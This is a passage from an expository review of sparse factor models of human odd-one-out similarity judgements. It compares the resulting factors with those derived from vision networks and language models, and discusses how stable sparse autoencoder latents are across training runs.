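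The model gives every object a loading of zero or more on each factor. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their loadings, and the probability of choosing a pair grows exponentially with its similarity. If x, y and z are the loadings of the three objects, then

P(z is the odd one out) = e^(x·y) / (e^(x·y) + e^(x·z) + e^(y·z))

Statisticians call this formula a softmax. The following loadings are invented to show how it works.

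| Object | Food | Red | Cosmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, the tomato and the lipstick 1.2 × 1 = 1.2, and the milk and the lipstick 0. The exponentials are 4.48, 3.32 and 1, which add up to 8.80. The model therefore predicts that 51 per cent of people will pick the lipstick as the odd one out, 38 per cent the milk and 11 per cent the tomato. If we replace the milk with a table that has no loading on any of these factors, the chance that people pair the tomato with the lipstick rises from 38 to 62 per cent (3.32/5.32), although neither object's loadings have changed.

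Training adjusts the loadings to minimise

L = −Σ log P(the choice that the person made) + λ Σ (all loadings)

The first sum runs over all the judgements and the second over all objects and factors. As in an SAE, the penalty drives many loadings to zero. The similarities between all pairs of objects form the table ZZᵀ, so this is a factorisation in which the same loadings serve as both Z and D. Without the penalty and the ban on negative numbers, the rotation problem would make the factors arbitrary.

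Zheng and colleagues point out that their model combines two older approaches to similarity, one that counts shared properties and one that measures closeness on continuous scales. If two objects are animals and the third is a tool, the animals share many more factors with each other than with the tool, so people will probably pair them. Three animals share most of their factors, so the choice depends on how much of each factor they have. When all three objects belong to different categories, people may pair two because of a minor likeness, such as both photographs being very red.

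### What the factors predict

Zheng and colleagues trained the model on about 1.45 million judgements, roughly 0.14 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. They started with 90 factors and kept 49 after discarding those with loadings near zero. Some correspond to categories, such as animals, food, clothes and furniture. Others correspond to materials, such as metal and wood, or to appearance, such as being red.

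To test the model, the researchers gave new triplets to people, with at least 20 answering each one. On average, 67.3 per cent of people gave the most popular answer to a triplet, so no model that makes the same prediction for everybody could do better. The factors predicted 63.7 per cent of the choices, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The model therefore achieved about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. Word vectors that other researchers had derived from large amounts of text reached only 49 per cent.

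A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The researchers retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects, so it had to predict their similarity from how each compared with other objects. Its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the similarities calculated from people's choices.

Zheng and colleagues also used the model to predict how typical people judge an object to be of its category. They took the dot product of the object's loadings with the average loadings of its category, which is essentially Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score with learned factors in place of listed properties. The correlations with people's typicality ratings were 0.69 for weapons, 0.67 for vehicles and 0.55 for fruit, but only 0.34 for tools and −0.14 for animals. The median over nine categories was 0.55, well below the correlations that Rosch and Mervis found.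 Part of the reason may be that a random triplet rarely contains three animals, so the judgements give little information about how animals differ.

To test category membership, the researchers assigned each of 318 objects to one of 23 categories, using the category of its nearest neighbour. This was correct for 84.6 per cent of the objects. The best word vectors did just as well on this test and about as well on typicality, so neither result depends on having factorised human judgements.

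Rotating the factors would leave all these predictions unchanged, so the predictions are good evidence only that the model has recovered which objects people find similar. To get evidence about the factors themselves, we have to check whether they reappear and whether people can recognise them.

Zheng and colleagues reran the model 11 times from different random starts and got between 47 and 50 factors. On average, about 39 of these matched a factor from another run with a correlation of at least 0.8. The published version, *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), also describes 49 reproducible factors. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on that paper, notes that people gave most of the factors consistent labels. Unlike many SAE latents, most of the factors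 recur across random starts, though every run used the same constraints on the same data.

The researchers also tried to predict each factor from 5,929 properties that people had listed for objects in another study. For example, "is red" was the main predictor of the red factor. The median correlation between a factor and its prediction was 0.58, so the listed properties typically account for about a third of the variation in a factor. The rest could be noise, or something that people see in the photographs but don't think to list.

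### From 49 factors to 66

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended the data to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. They first fitted the model to different-sized subsets of the original data to see how the number of factors grew. From this trend, they estimated that the number would reach about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million judgements and level off at about 67.5. The model fitted to the full data had 66 factors, close to the predicted 66.5.

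The extra factors did not improve the overall score, which was 64.1 per cent compared with 64.6 per cent for the original model. They did help with finer distinctions. The new model predicted similarity better than the original for seven of eight older sets of ratings, each covering objects within one category, such as animals or vehicles. Some new factors came from splitting old ones. For example, the original model had a factor that mixed being a plant with being green, and the new model separated them. The new model also had a factor for desserts rather than for food in general.

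The penalty explains why factors separate as the data grow. Suppose two plants each have a loading of 1 on "plant" and 1 on "green". These two factors contribute 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the plants' similarity and add 2 to the penalty for each plant. A single merged factor with a loading of 1.41 contributes the same amount to the similarity but adds only 1.41 to the penalty for each plant. The merged factor gives the wrong similarities for green bottles and brown tree trunks, but if there are few judgements about such things, the smaller penalty outweighs these errors. With more judgements, the errors add more to the loss, and separate factors give the lower loss.

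So 49 was the number of distinctions that 1.45 million judgements could support under this penalty, not the number of dimensions in people's concepts of objects. The successful prediction of 66 is good evidence that more judgements of the same kind would add little, but it does not establish that people organise objects along 66 or 67 dimensions. As Zheng and colleagues say, people know a great deal about objects that this task does not require them to use.

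There may be no definite number of factors. Gauthaman (2025) describes earlier work on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what people see, which found that variation in its responses is spread over thousands of dimensions. Each dimension accounts for a little less variation than the one before, with no obvious cut-off. Gauthaman applies the same kind of analysis to the odd-one-out judgements. If they follow a similar pattern, any list of factors is part of a longer series, cut off at an arbitrary point.

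### The same approach for any table of similarities

A newer method also casts doubt on the number 66. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, work from a table S of similarities between pairs instead of individual choices. They look for a table W without negative numbers such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

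For the odd-one-out data, the similarity of two objects is (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of triplets in which both appeared and c is the number of those in which people chose the third object as the odd one out. With 4.7 million judgements, each pair appeared about eight times on average. The method found 35 factors in these data, about half as many as the earlier model, but predicted new choices almost as well (63.97 per cent, compared with 64.12 per cent).

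Mahner and colleagues choose the number of factors by hiding some similarities and checking how well the model predicts them. But the visible similarities may already determine the hidden ones. If there is only one factor, for instance, the similarity of A and B is always s(A, C) × s(B, D) / s(C, D). A model with too many factors can also reproduce that value, so the test may not penalise it. The researchers avoid this by hiding so many similarities that the visible ones no longer determine the rest.

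They applied the method to several kinds of data, including brain recordings and a neural network's activations, and found between 2 and 268 factors. The results for human behavioural data are below.

| Data | Items | Factors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of faces, bodies and objects, arranged by similarity | 92 | 2 | over 0.99 |
| Similarity ratings of varied images | 120 | 6 | over 0.99 |
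| Similarity ratings of animal images | 120 | 10 | over 0.99 |
| Odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.96 |
| Word associations | 8,647 | 268 | 0.94 |

Reliability here measures how well the factors agree between runs from different random starts. The lowest value for any data set was 0.82, for brain scans. The method therefore keeps finding the same solution to the same table, but other people or a different set of objects might not produce the same factors.

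The number of factors also depends on what people are comparing. The method needed more factors for the 120 animals than for the 120 varied images, perhaps because people notice finer differences when everything they see is an animal. It separated birds from insects in the animal set. In the set with only two factors, it distinguished animate from inanimate things.

Word associations can cover concepts that can't be photographed. More than 90,000 people saw cue words and gave three associated words for each. The factors learned from these responses included alcoholic drinks and food, but also physical strength and affection. They predicted separate ratings of the words on nine scales, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how positive a word is. However, association is different from similarity, since "car" brings "road" to mind even though cars are not much like roads.

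Mahner and colleagues tested when the factors can be trusted by generating artificial similarities from known factors and checking whether their method recovered them. It did so accurately when each item had only a few factors, and moderate noise made little difference. Recovery worsened as the true factors became more diffuse, with many overlapping factors in every item. This is a serious limitation because human concepts may well be diffuse. If they are, non-negativity and sparsity would still favour neat factors, and those factors could be highly reliable without being the true ones.

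A clear label does not show that people used a factor in their judgements. Mahner and colleagues warn that if a model has more factors than the data contain, the surplus ones can capture noise and still look meaningful. For example, a factor that is large for a trumpet, a tuba and a trophy is easy to call "brass", even if nobody considered brass when making the judgements. They also note that their method could miss similarities that depend on interactions between factors, and that it does not represent hierarchies of broad and narrow distinctions.

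### Different people, pictures and instructions

The odd-one-out models combine the answers of thousands of people and treat all disagreement as chance. Suppose half of the people always pair the tomato with the milk, because they go by kind, and half always pair it with the lipstick, because they go by colour. Each person is consistent, but a model of the combined data can only represent the tomato as equally similar to both, with people choosing between them at random.

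Hebart and colleagues found signs that such differences are common. When the same person saw a triplet twice, the two answers agreed 86 per cent of the time, but agreement between different people limited a combined model to about 68 per cent. The 86 per cent figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of what looks like noise in the combined data may be stable differences between individuals, and the 66 factors may not describe any one person's concepts.

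Each object had only one photograph, so the loadings reflect both the picture and the concept. If the photographed apple is red, the model will give APPLE a high loading on "red". *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* addresses this problem by using a neural network to estimate separate loadings for each of many photographs of an object. The influence of appearance is even clearer in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which applied the same general approach to 600 photographs of 200 materials. Its 36 factors include "green" and "repetitive", which describe how a surface looks more than what people know about the material.

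People's answers also depend on what they think similarity means. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave different groups of students different instructions for comparing 190 objects from the same collection. Some chose the two objects most similar in appearance (size, colour and shape), some chose the two most similar as concepts (what people use them for and how they interact with them), and the rest chose the two they would be most likely to find together in the real world. For each instruction, one group saw photographs and another saw words.

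The instructions could reverse the answer. In one example the researchers gave participants, a chick goes with a parrot if the question is which concepts are similar, since both are birds, but with a tractor if the question is what people find together, since both could be on a farm. The photograph and word versions of an instruction gave similar patterns, and the patterns clustered by instruction, so what people were asked to compare had a clear effect that did not depend on seeing pictures.

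As with judgements of similarity and difference, a factor model can accommodate this by changing its weights. Suppose the chick has loadings of 1 on both "bird" and "farm", the parrot 1 on "bird" only, and the tractor 1 on "farm" only. If the question about places gives "farm" a weight of 2 and "bird" a weight of 0.5, the similarity is 2 for the chick and the tractor and 0.5 for the chick and the parrot. The softmax then predicts that 74 per cent of people will pair the chick with the tractor. Swapping the weights gives the same percentage for the chick and the parrot. So the experiment does not rule out a common set of factors. But in the original task, which left people free to decide what similarity means, the factors come from an unknown mixture of these questions. A factor that matters for only one question could be weak in the mixture, and the penalty might remove it.

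Other ways of measuring similarity may produce yet another mixture. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compares eight tasks, including rating pairs, sorting things into piles and choosing the odd one out. It starts from the observation that researchers know little about whether these tasks measure the same thing.

People also use concepts for more than judging similarity. Factors that predict odd-one-out choices almost perfectly could still leave out what people rely on to draw inferences, combine concepts or explain things. Riesenhuber adds that the original study covered only concrete concepts, although he thinks researchers could extend the method to abstract ones by using words.

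### Trees, rings and grids

All the methods so far assume that similarity comes from factors and then look for the best ones. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, treated the type of structure as something to discover as well. Their candidates included separate clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids. Each form F is a family of possible graphs, and each graph G is one way of arranging the items, such as a particular tree of animals. The model scores every combination with Bayes' rule:

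P(G, F | data) ∝ P(data | G) × P(G | F) × P(F)

The first term on the right is high when items close together in the graph have similar properties. The second is higher for simpler graphs, so a complicated graph is chosen only if it fits the data much better than a simple one. The third gives each form the same prior probability. The highest-scoring form was a tree for animals, a ring for colours, and a line from liberal to conservative for US Supreme Court judges.

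Factors can also fit such data. For example, suppose red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple form a ring, and each colour has a similarity of 2 to itself, 1 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to the other colours. Six factors, one for each pair of neighbours, reproduce these similarities exactly if both colours in the pair have a loading of 1 and the others have a loading of 0. Orange then has a loading of 1 on "red–orange" and 1 on "orange–yellow", so its dot product is 2 with itself, 1 with red or yellow, and 0 with any other colour.

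This is also the only solution with six non-negative factors. No factor can include two colours whose similarity is 0, so each factor covers at most one pair of neighbours. There are six such pairs, so each must have its own factor, and only loadings of 1 give the right totals. The simplest description of the data is that the colours form a ring, but a factorisation would instead give a separate factor for each pair of neighbours. It would fit perfectly, use few factors per item and reappear on every run. Its factors might even seem easy to interpret, with "red–orange" labelled as warm colours.

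The six factors and the ring differ in which new colours they allow. The factors would allow a colour with loadings on both "red–orange" and "green–blue", which would be similar to red, orange, green and blue but not to yellow or purple. No position on the ring has these similarities. Unlike a set of factors alone, a structural form restricts how the factors can combine.

Trees are another example. We can turn each branch of a tree into a factor, so that a robin has loadings on ANIMAL and BIRD and a trout has loadings on ANIMAL and FISH. But the factors would also allow something to be a bird but not an animal, or both a bird and a fish. The rule against these combinations is an important part of what people know about animals, and it is a fact about the whole table of loadings, not about any one factor.

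A single form, such as a tree, can miss some of the similarities people see. People compare a tomato with milk because both are food and with a lipstick because both are red, but no single tree can put the tomato in both groups. Factors handle such overlaps easily. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model is also limited to the forms it starts with. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* criticises the model's reliance on this explicit initial knowledge and proposes one that searches a much wider range of graphs, preferring those with few connections. That preference is also an assumption, closely related to the sparsity that factor methods rely on.

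A good fit by factors is weak evidence that people's concepts are made of factors, unless the factors also fit better than a rival structure. Zheng and colleagues made one such comparison by replacing the dot product with the straight-line distance between objects, and got similar but slightly worse results. This slightly favours shared factors over positions in a space, but the comparison did not include trees or rings.

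The overall score on odd-one-out choices would be a poor test of how people organise the objects within a category. If one object in ten is an animal, only about one random triplet in a thousand consists entirely of animals. A model that had learned nothing about how animals relate to one another, and so guessed on those triplets, would lose only about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. To find out whether people organise animals as a tree or as overlapping factors, researchers would need to collect many more all-animal triplets and fit both kinds of model to them.

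## People and models compared on the same similarity task

Researchers can also give a neural network the odd-one-out test and factorise its choices by the method they use for people. They can then compare the two sets of factors for the same objects one by one. Most claims that a learned factor stands for a concept rely on a label that somebody chose after looking at the factor's highest-scoring items. Researchers can check such a claim against a human factor with the same label.

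### Giving the task to a network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, mainly studied VGG-16, a network from the mid-2010s that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They gave it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects that people had judged. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so the researchers worked out its choices from the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer. In each triplet of photographs, they treated the pair whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar, and the third photograph as the odd one out.

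If the dot products are 41 for the tomato and the milk, 40 for the tomato and the lipstick, and 12 for the milk and the lipstick, the network always picks the lipstick as the odd one out, whereas people would probably be divided. Mahner and colleagues simulated 20 million choices in this way, which is less than one in 100,000 of the possible triplets.

They factorised these choices and the 4.7 million human judgements with a Bayesian relative of the earlier odd-one-out model. It starts with 150 factors, pushes loadings towards zero, and discards any factor that too few objects clearly have. It kept 70 factors for VGG-16 and 68 for people. The network's factors captured 84.03 per cent of the variance in its similarities. The human factors captured 82.85 per cent of the variance in people's similarities, which is 91.20 per cent of the variance explainable given the noise in the data.

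The close match between 70 and 68 factors is weak evidence that people and models share a structure, because other methods found 66 and 35 factors in the same human data. The comparison should rest on whether the factors themselves correspond.

### What the factors look like

Twelve people labelled the network's factors after looking at photographs with high loadings on them. Many factors were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness and things that are green. Two experts then classed the factors from both people and the network as semantic (about what an object is or is for), visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing which source each factor came from. They agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

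The factors for people were mostly semantic, while those for VGG-16 were mostly visual or mixed. The raters found few factors unclear in either set (about 7 per cent for people and 9 per cent for VGG-16). But a supplement to the preprint *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) shows that factors the raters could not interpret had more influence in the network, where they made up 8.02 per cent of the total loadings, compared with 3.83 per cent for people.

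One possible explanation is that the experimenters told people to focus on the object, while the network processed the whole photograph. To test this, the researchers collected 80 answers to each of 300 triplets under each of two instructions, to focus on the object or on the entire image. Choices agreed about as well between the two instructions (0.872) as among people told to focus on the object (0.874). People told to focus on the object apparently take in the whole picture anyway, so this explanation looks unlikely. Kim and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared instructions that asked about appearance, concepts or places.

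VGG-16's age does not seem to explain its difference from people. Mahner and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP, and all of them relied more on visual properties than people did. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, did so less than the others. VGG-16's match to people was not unusually poor. Within VGG-16, the earliest layers were the most visual, and the second-to-last layer was the closest to people. These are all fairly old image networks, so the result may not hold for models that learn from large amounts of text.

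### The same label on different factors

Mahner and colleagues then tested whether the labels were accurate. They first fitted a regression that predicts a photograph's loadings from the network's activation for it. The regression explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in every factor, so they could estimate loadings for images new to the network.

The researchers used this regression in three ways. They made heat maps of which parts of a photograph contributed most to a factor. They used an image generator to make new pictures with as much of a factor as possible. They also edited photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or changing the background around a manhole. The results generally fitted the labels, and many of the factors met the usual standards for interpreting networks.

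The direct comparison with people was less favourable. In the best-matched pair of factors, the human and network loadings correlated at 0.80, so they shared 64 per cent of their variance. The correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs. Object similarities calculated from all the factors correlated at 0.55 between people and the network. Accounting for 95 per cent of this agreement took 40 of the network's factors, so it did not come from a few good matches.

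A factor related to animals was one of the better matches, but some photographs of animals had high loadings on the human factor and very low ones on the network's. The network's factor was also high for cages, mesh and some natural objects other than animals. Similarly, the network's factor for string-like things included objects that were not like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

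An example with invented loadings shows how two such factors can get the same label.

| Object | Human factor | Network factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 |
| Horse | 3 | 3 |
| Trout | 2 | 0 |
| Snail | 2 | 0 |
| Cage | 0 | 2 |
| Wire fence | 0 | 2 |
| Chair, cup and shoe | 0 | 0 |

The three highest-scoring objects are the same for both factors, so anyone who looked only at those would call both factors "animal". Yet the correlation between the two sets of loadings is only 0.56 over all ten objects. Editing a dog out of a photograph would lower both loadings, and an image generator set to maximise either factor might well produce a dog. These tests would confirm the label without showing that the network's factor gives trout too low a loading and cage too high a one. We have to look at the whole range of loadings to find such errors, including animals that score low and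 other things that score fairly high.

Labels can also be too vague to distinguish factors. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies the 66 human factors to models that handle both text and images, lists labels such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". A factor for wood and a separate factor for the colour brown would both fit the first label.

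The differences also affected which factors determined the choices. For a random sample of 10 million triplets, the researchers removed one factor at a time and recorded which removal changed the predicted choice most. Semantic factors mattered most for people, while visual and mixed factors mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different factors. If both pair a lemon with a banana, for example, one may rely on FRUIT and the other on YELLOW. Agreement on the task is therefore weak evidence that a network has the factors people use.

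### Language models as subjects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They directly asked two models to pick the odd one out, using the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

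The researchers used the same type of factorisation as for the original human data and kept 66 factors for each model. They chose 66 to match the human set, after finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60, so the equal number of factors is not independent evidence that the models match people.

| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that the factors predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
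| Limit set by inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Factors that raters found easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Factors that correlate above 0.4 with a human factor | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Du and colleagues divide the first row by the second and get 87.1, 85.9 and 95.4 per cent. These figures overstate the fit because they aren't corrected for guessing. The third row, which is corrected, shows that the factors left more of the models' behaviour unexplained than of people's.

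The models differed from people in some obvious ways. ChatGPT-3.5 had no factors for colours such as red and black, which is not surprising because its input was names and descriptions instead of photographs. Gemini Pro Vision was given the photographs and had factors for round or grainy things, but it also lacked specific colour factors. Both models made some finer distinctions than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 separated wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini Pro Vision had separate factors for fluids and containers, where people had one factor for fluids. However, it merged the human factors for animals and disgusting things into one for insects.

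The two models also used fewer factors at a time than people did. For ChatGPT-3.5, keeping 3 to 8 factors per object preserved 95 to 99 per cent of predictive performance, while for people it took 7 to 13 factors. The two models were more semantic than people, but VGG-16 was more visual, so the networks do not all differ from people in the same direction.

Du and colleagues also compared the factors with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They predicted each scene's loadings on the factors and checked whether scenes with similar loadings produced similar brain activity. The match was good in areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. Over the whole brain, the ChatGPT-3.5 factors did about 60 per cent as well as the human factors, and the Gemini factors about 85 per cent. When they used the factors to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures were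 90 per cent for ChatGPT-3.5 and nearly 100 per cent for Gemini.

These results are good evidence that the models' similarities have something in common with the brain's, but much weaker evidence about individual factors, since rotating the factors would not change either result.

### Why the conclusions differ

Differences in training are probably part of the explanation. VGG-16 learned to assign 1,000 labels to photographs, while language models learn from text in which people describe what things are for and how they relate. But the studies also measured different things. Mahner and colleagues calculated choices from activations, while Du and colleagues asked the models for an answer.

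Du and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying both approaches on two models whose activations they could access. The table shows how closely the resulting similarities between 48 objects correlated with people's.

| Model | From the model's answers | From its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, text only | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL, text and images | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Asking the model instead of using its activations made a large difference for Qwen2-VL, but the activations came only from the part of the model that processes images, while the answers also depended on its language component. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of asking. For Llama, the two methods matched people almost equally well, but their results correlated with each other at only 0.55. The methods evidently captured partly different things about the model, and it isn't obvious that either shows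 its real conceptual structure.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the structure of 30 concepts in more than one way, including from lists of properties and similarity judgements. The structure was coherent across these methods in people but not in language models. Newer models may well do better, but a good match on one task is less convincing if a different task would reveal a different structure.

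The two studies also set different standards for a match. Du and colleagues describe a correlation above 0.4 as strong, although two factors with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance. They also count 38 of the 66 factors as common to people and both models, using a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 4 per cent of variance shared. The two factors in the invented animal example would pass both tests. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how high a correlation should count as a match. If the aim is to recover a human concept, 0.4 seems too low, because a factor could reach it while missing many members of the category.

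### Comparing whole spaces

Other studies compare the overall arrangement of objects instead of individual factors. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. They asked each model which of two named objects was more similar to a third, drawing from a set of 128. They estimated from a known bound that placing n items in d dimensions takes about n × d × log₂n judgements. This is about 26,900 for 128 items in 30 dimensions (128 × 30 × 7), so they collected 35,000 from each model.

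The researchers then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's space to fit the human one, and measured how much of the variance in the human space the fitted model space explained. A close fit can show that a model arranges objects much as people do, but because the method allows rotation, it can't show that the model's factors match theirs.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a clearly better match. The number of parameters mattered little, but the paper is less clear about other measures of size. Its abstract emphasises the size of the attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens), while the caption to its regression results emphasises the width of other components and the amount of text a model can process at once.

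Instruction tuning may improve a model's concepts, but it could also just make the model better at answering the question. A model without this training may have similar knowledge but fail to use it when asked to choose between two words. Studdiford and colleagues asked every model the same question because nobody knows which activations to compare across such different designs. This is reasonable, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate.

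Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, set a harder test of the overall arrangement. An ordinary correlation compares a person's distance between dog and cat with the model's distance between the same two objects. A model can score well by keeping animals apart from vehicles, even if it gets the relations among animals wrong. Takahashi and colleagues withheld the objects' identities and tried to match them using distances alone. In simplified form, the method looks for the matching m that minimises

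Σ (D(i, j) − D′(m(i), m(j)))²

where D is the human distance between objects i and j, and D′ is the model's distance between the objects matched to them. If a model puts every animal at the same distance from every other animal, and at the same distance from each vehicle, swapping the dog and the cat leaves the sum unchanged. The method can then identify them as animals but can't tell which is which.

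The best CLIP models matched about 20 per cent of the 1,854 objects correctly, compared with about 0.05 per cent for a random matching. Models trained on images without labels or captions did no better than chance on individual objects, but they matched objects to the right broad category more often than chance. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps models learn finer distinctions. The models also differed in their training images and designs, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. Even the best models mismatched about four out of five objects, so a fairly good overall correlation can hide many differences in detail.

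### Factors that many models share

A larger study gives a better idea of how well easily labelled factors predict what people do. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) factorised the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 factors and measured how consistently each factor reappeared in the other models.

Raters looked at the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 representative factors. They found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the factors that rarely reappeared across models, compared with 4 per cent of those that reappeared most consistently. About 80 per cent of the most consistent factors had semantic content, alone or mixed with visual content. People are therefore more likely to be able to interpret a factor that reappears in many models.

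Wide sharing is less useful as a sign that a factor matches one of people's own. The researchers split each model's factors into a more widely shared half and a less widely shared half, then used each half to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The more widely shared half was right 42 per cent of the time and the other half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Factors learned from human judgements predict about 64 per cent, which is a large difference even allowing for the disadvantage of using only half of a model's factors. The less widely shared factors also contributed about as much to the models' own similarities, so the factors that people could name left out much of how the models organised objects.

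Some of the human structure that models seem to lack may be present in their activations but wrongly weighted. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that the size and design of vision models barely affected how closely they matched human judgements, while training data and objectives mattered more. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved the match on two other sets, so it had learned more than the answers in the first set.

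*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* also fits a transformation to people's odd-one-out choices. It replaces an activation x with Wx + b, where W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned offset. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, W would have about 16.8 million entries, so it could pick up a lot of human structure from the judgements used in training. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that aligning models with human knowledge made them more robust and better at generalising. The improvement shows that the activations contain information people use, but finding the right combination required human judgements. A factorisation of the activations alone would lack the information needed to identify that combination.

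## Whether the factors found in language models are stable units

To count as one of a model's concepts, a latent shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices by whoever ran the factorisation. The odd-one-out models return most of the same factors when researchers rerun them on the same data. SAEs are less consistent, since their latents change with the random initialisation, the size of the dictionary and the amount of training data.

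### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on activations from Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting values. Latents come in no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

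Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia in separate runs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another run responded to fragments inside longer words.

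Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in another run, which averaged about 75 per cent. Roughly 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

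The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four of them damaged the reconstruction less than removing one stable latent. The two groups also differed in meaning. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, and phrases for 4 and 32 per cent respectively. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that frequent, semantically clear latents tend to survive a change of seed and that rare ones often don't. So the latents most likely to resemble human concepts are also the most likely to recur, although the Supreme Court latent shows that a single run can miss a meaningful one.

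In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2 per cent of latents strictly matched it. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, but the proof assumes that every best solution contains the same latents, which is itself in doubt.

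The design of the SAE also has a large effect on stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable in a ReLU design with about 62 active per token, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK design with 64 active. A researcher can therefore get more repeatable latents by accepting a worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from latents that had recurred across several runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

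### Splitting and combining

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one. Their small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text. This kind of splitting need not be a problem for finding human concepts, since people also divide birds into robins and penguins. It would be a problem if the larger SAE lost the broad latent or did something other than draw finer distinctions.

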